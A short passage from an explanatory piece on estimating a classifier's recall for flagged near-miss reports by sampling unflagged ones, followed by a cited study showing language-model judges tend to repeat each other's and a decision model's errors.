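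Once the classifier is in use, people will read the flagged reports anyway, so the engineer only needs to sample the rest to estimate recall. With the midpoint cut-off from the earlier invented scores, the model flags 227 reports, including 84 near misses, and leaves 773. If a random sample of 200 from those 773 contains four near misses, the model missed an estimated 4 × 773 / 200, or about 15, and its recall is about 84%. The interval is still wide, roughly 68% to 93%, but repeating the check each year will narrow it.

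A second model can't replace this reading, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models at grading essays, dialogues and other texts. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. On every set of rated criteria, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels, possibly because the raters had followed unwritten conventions.
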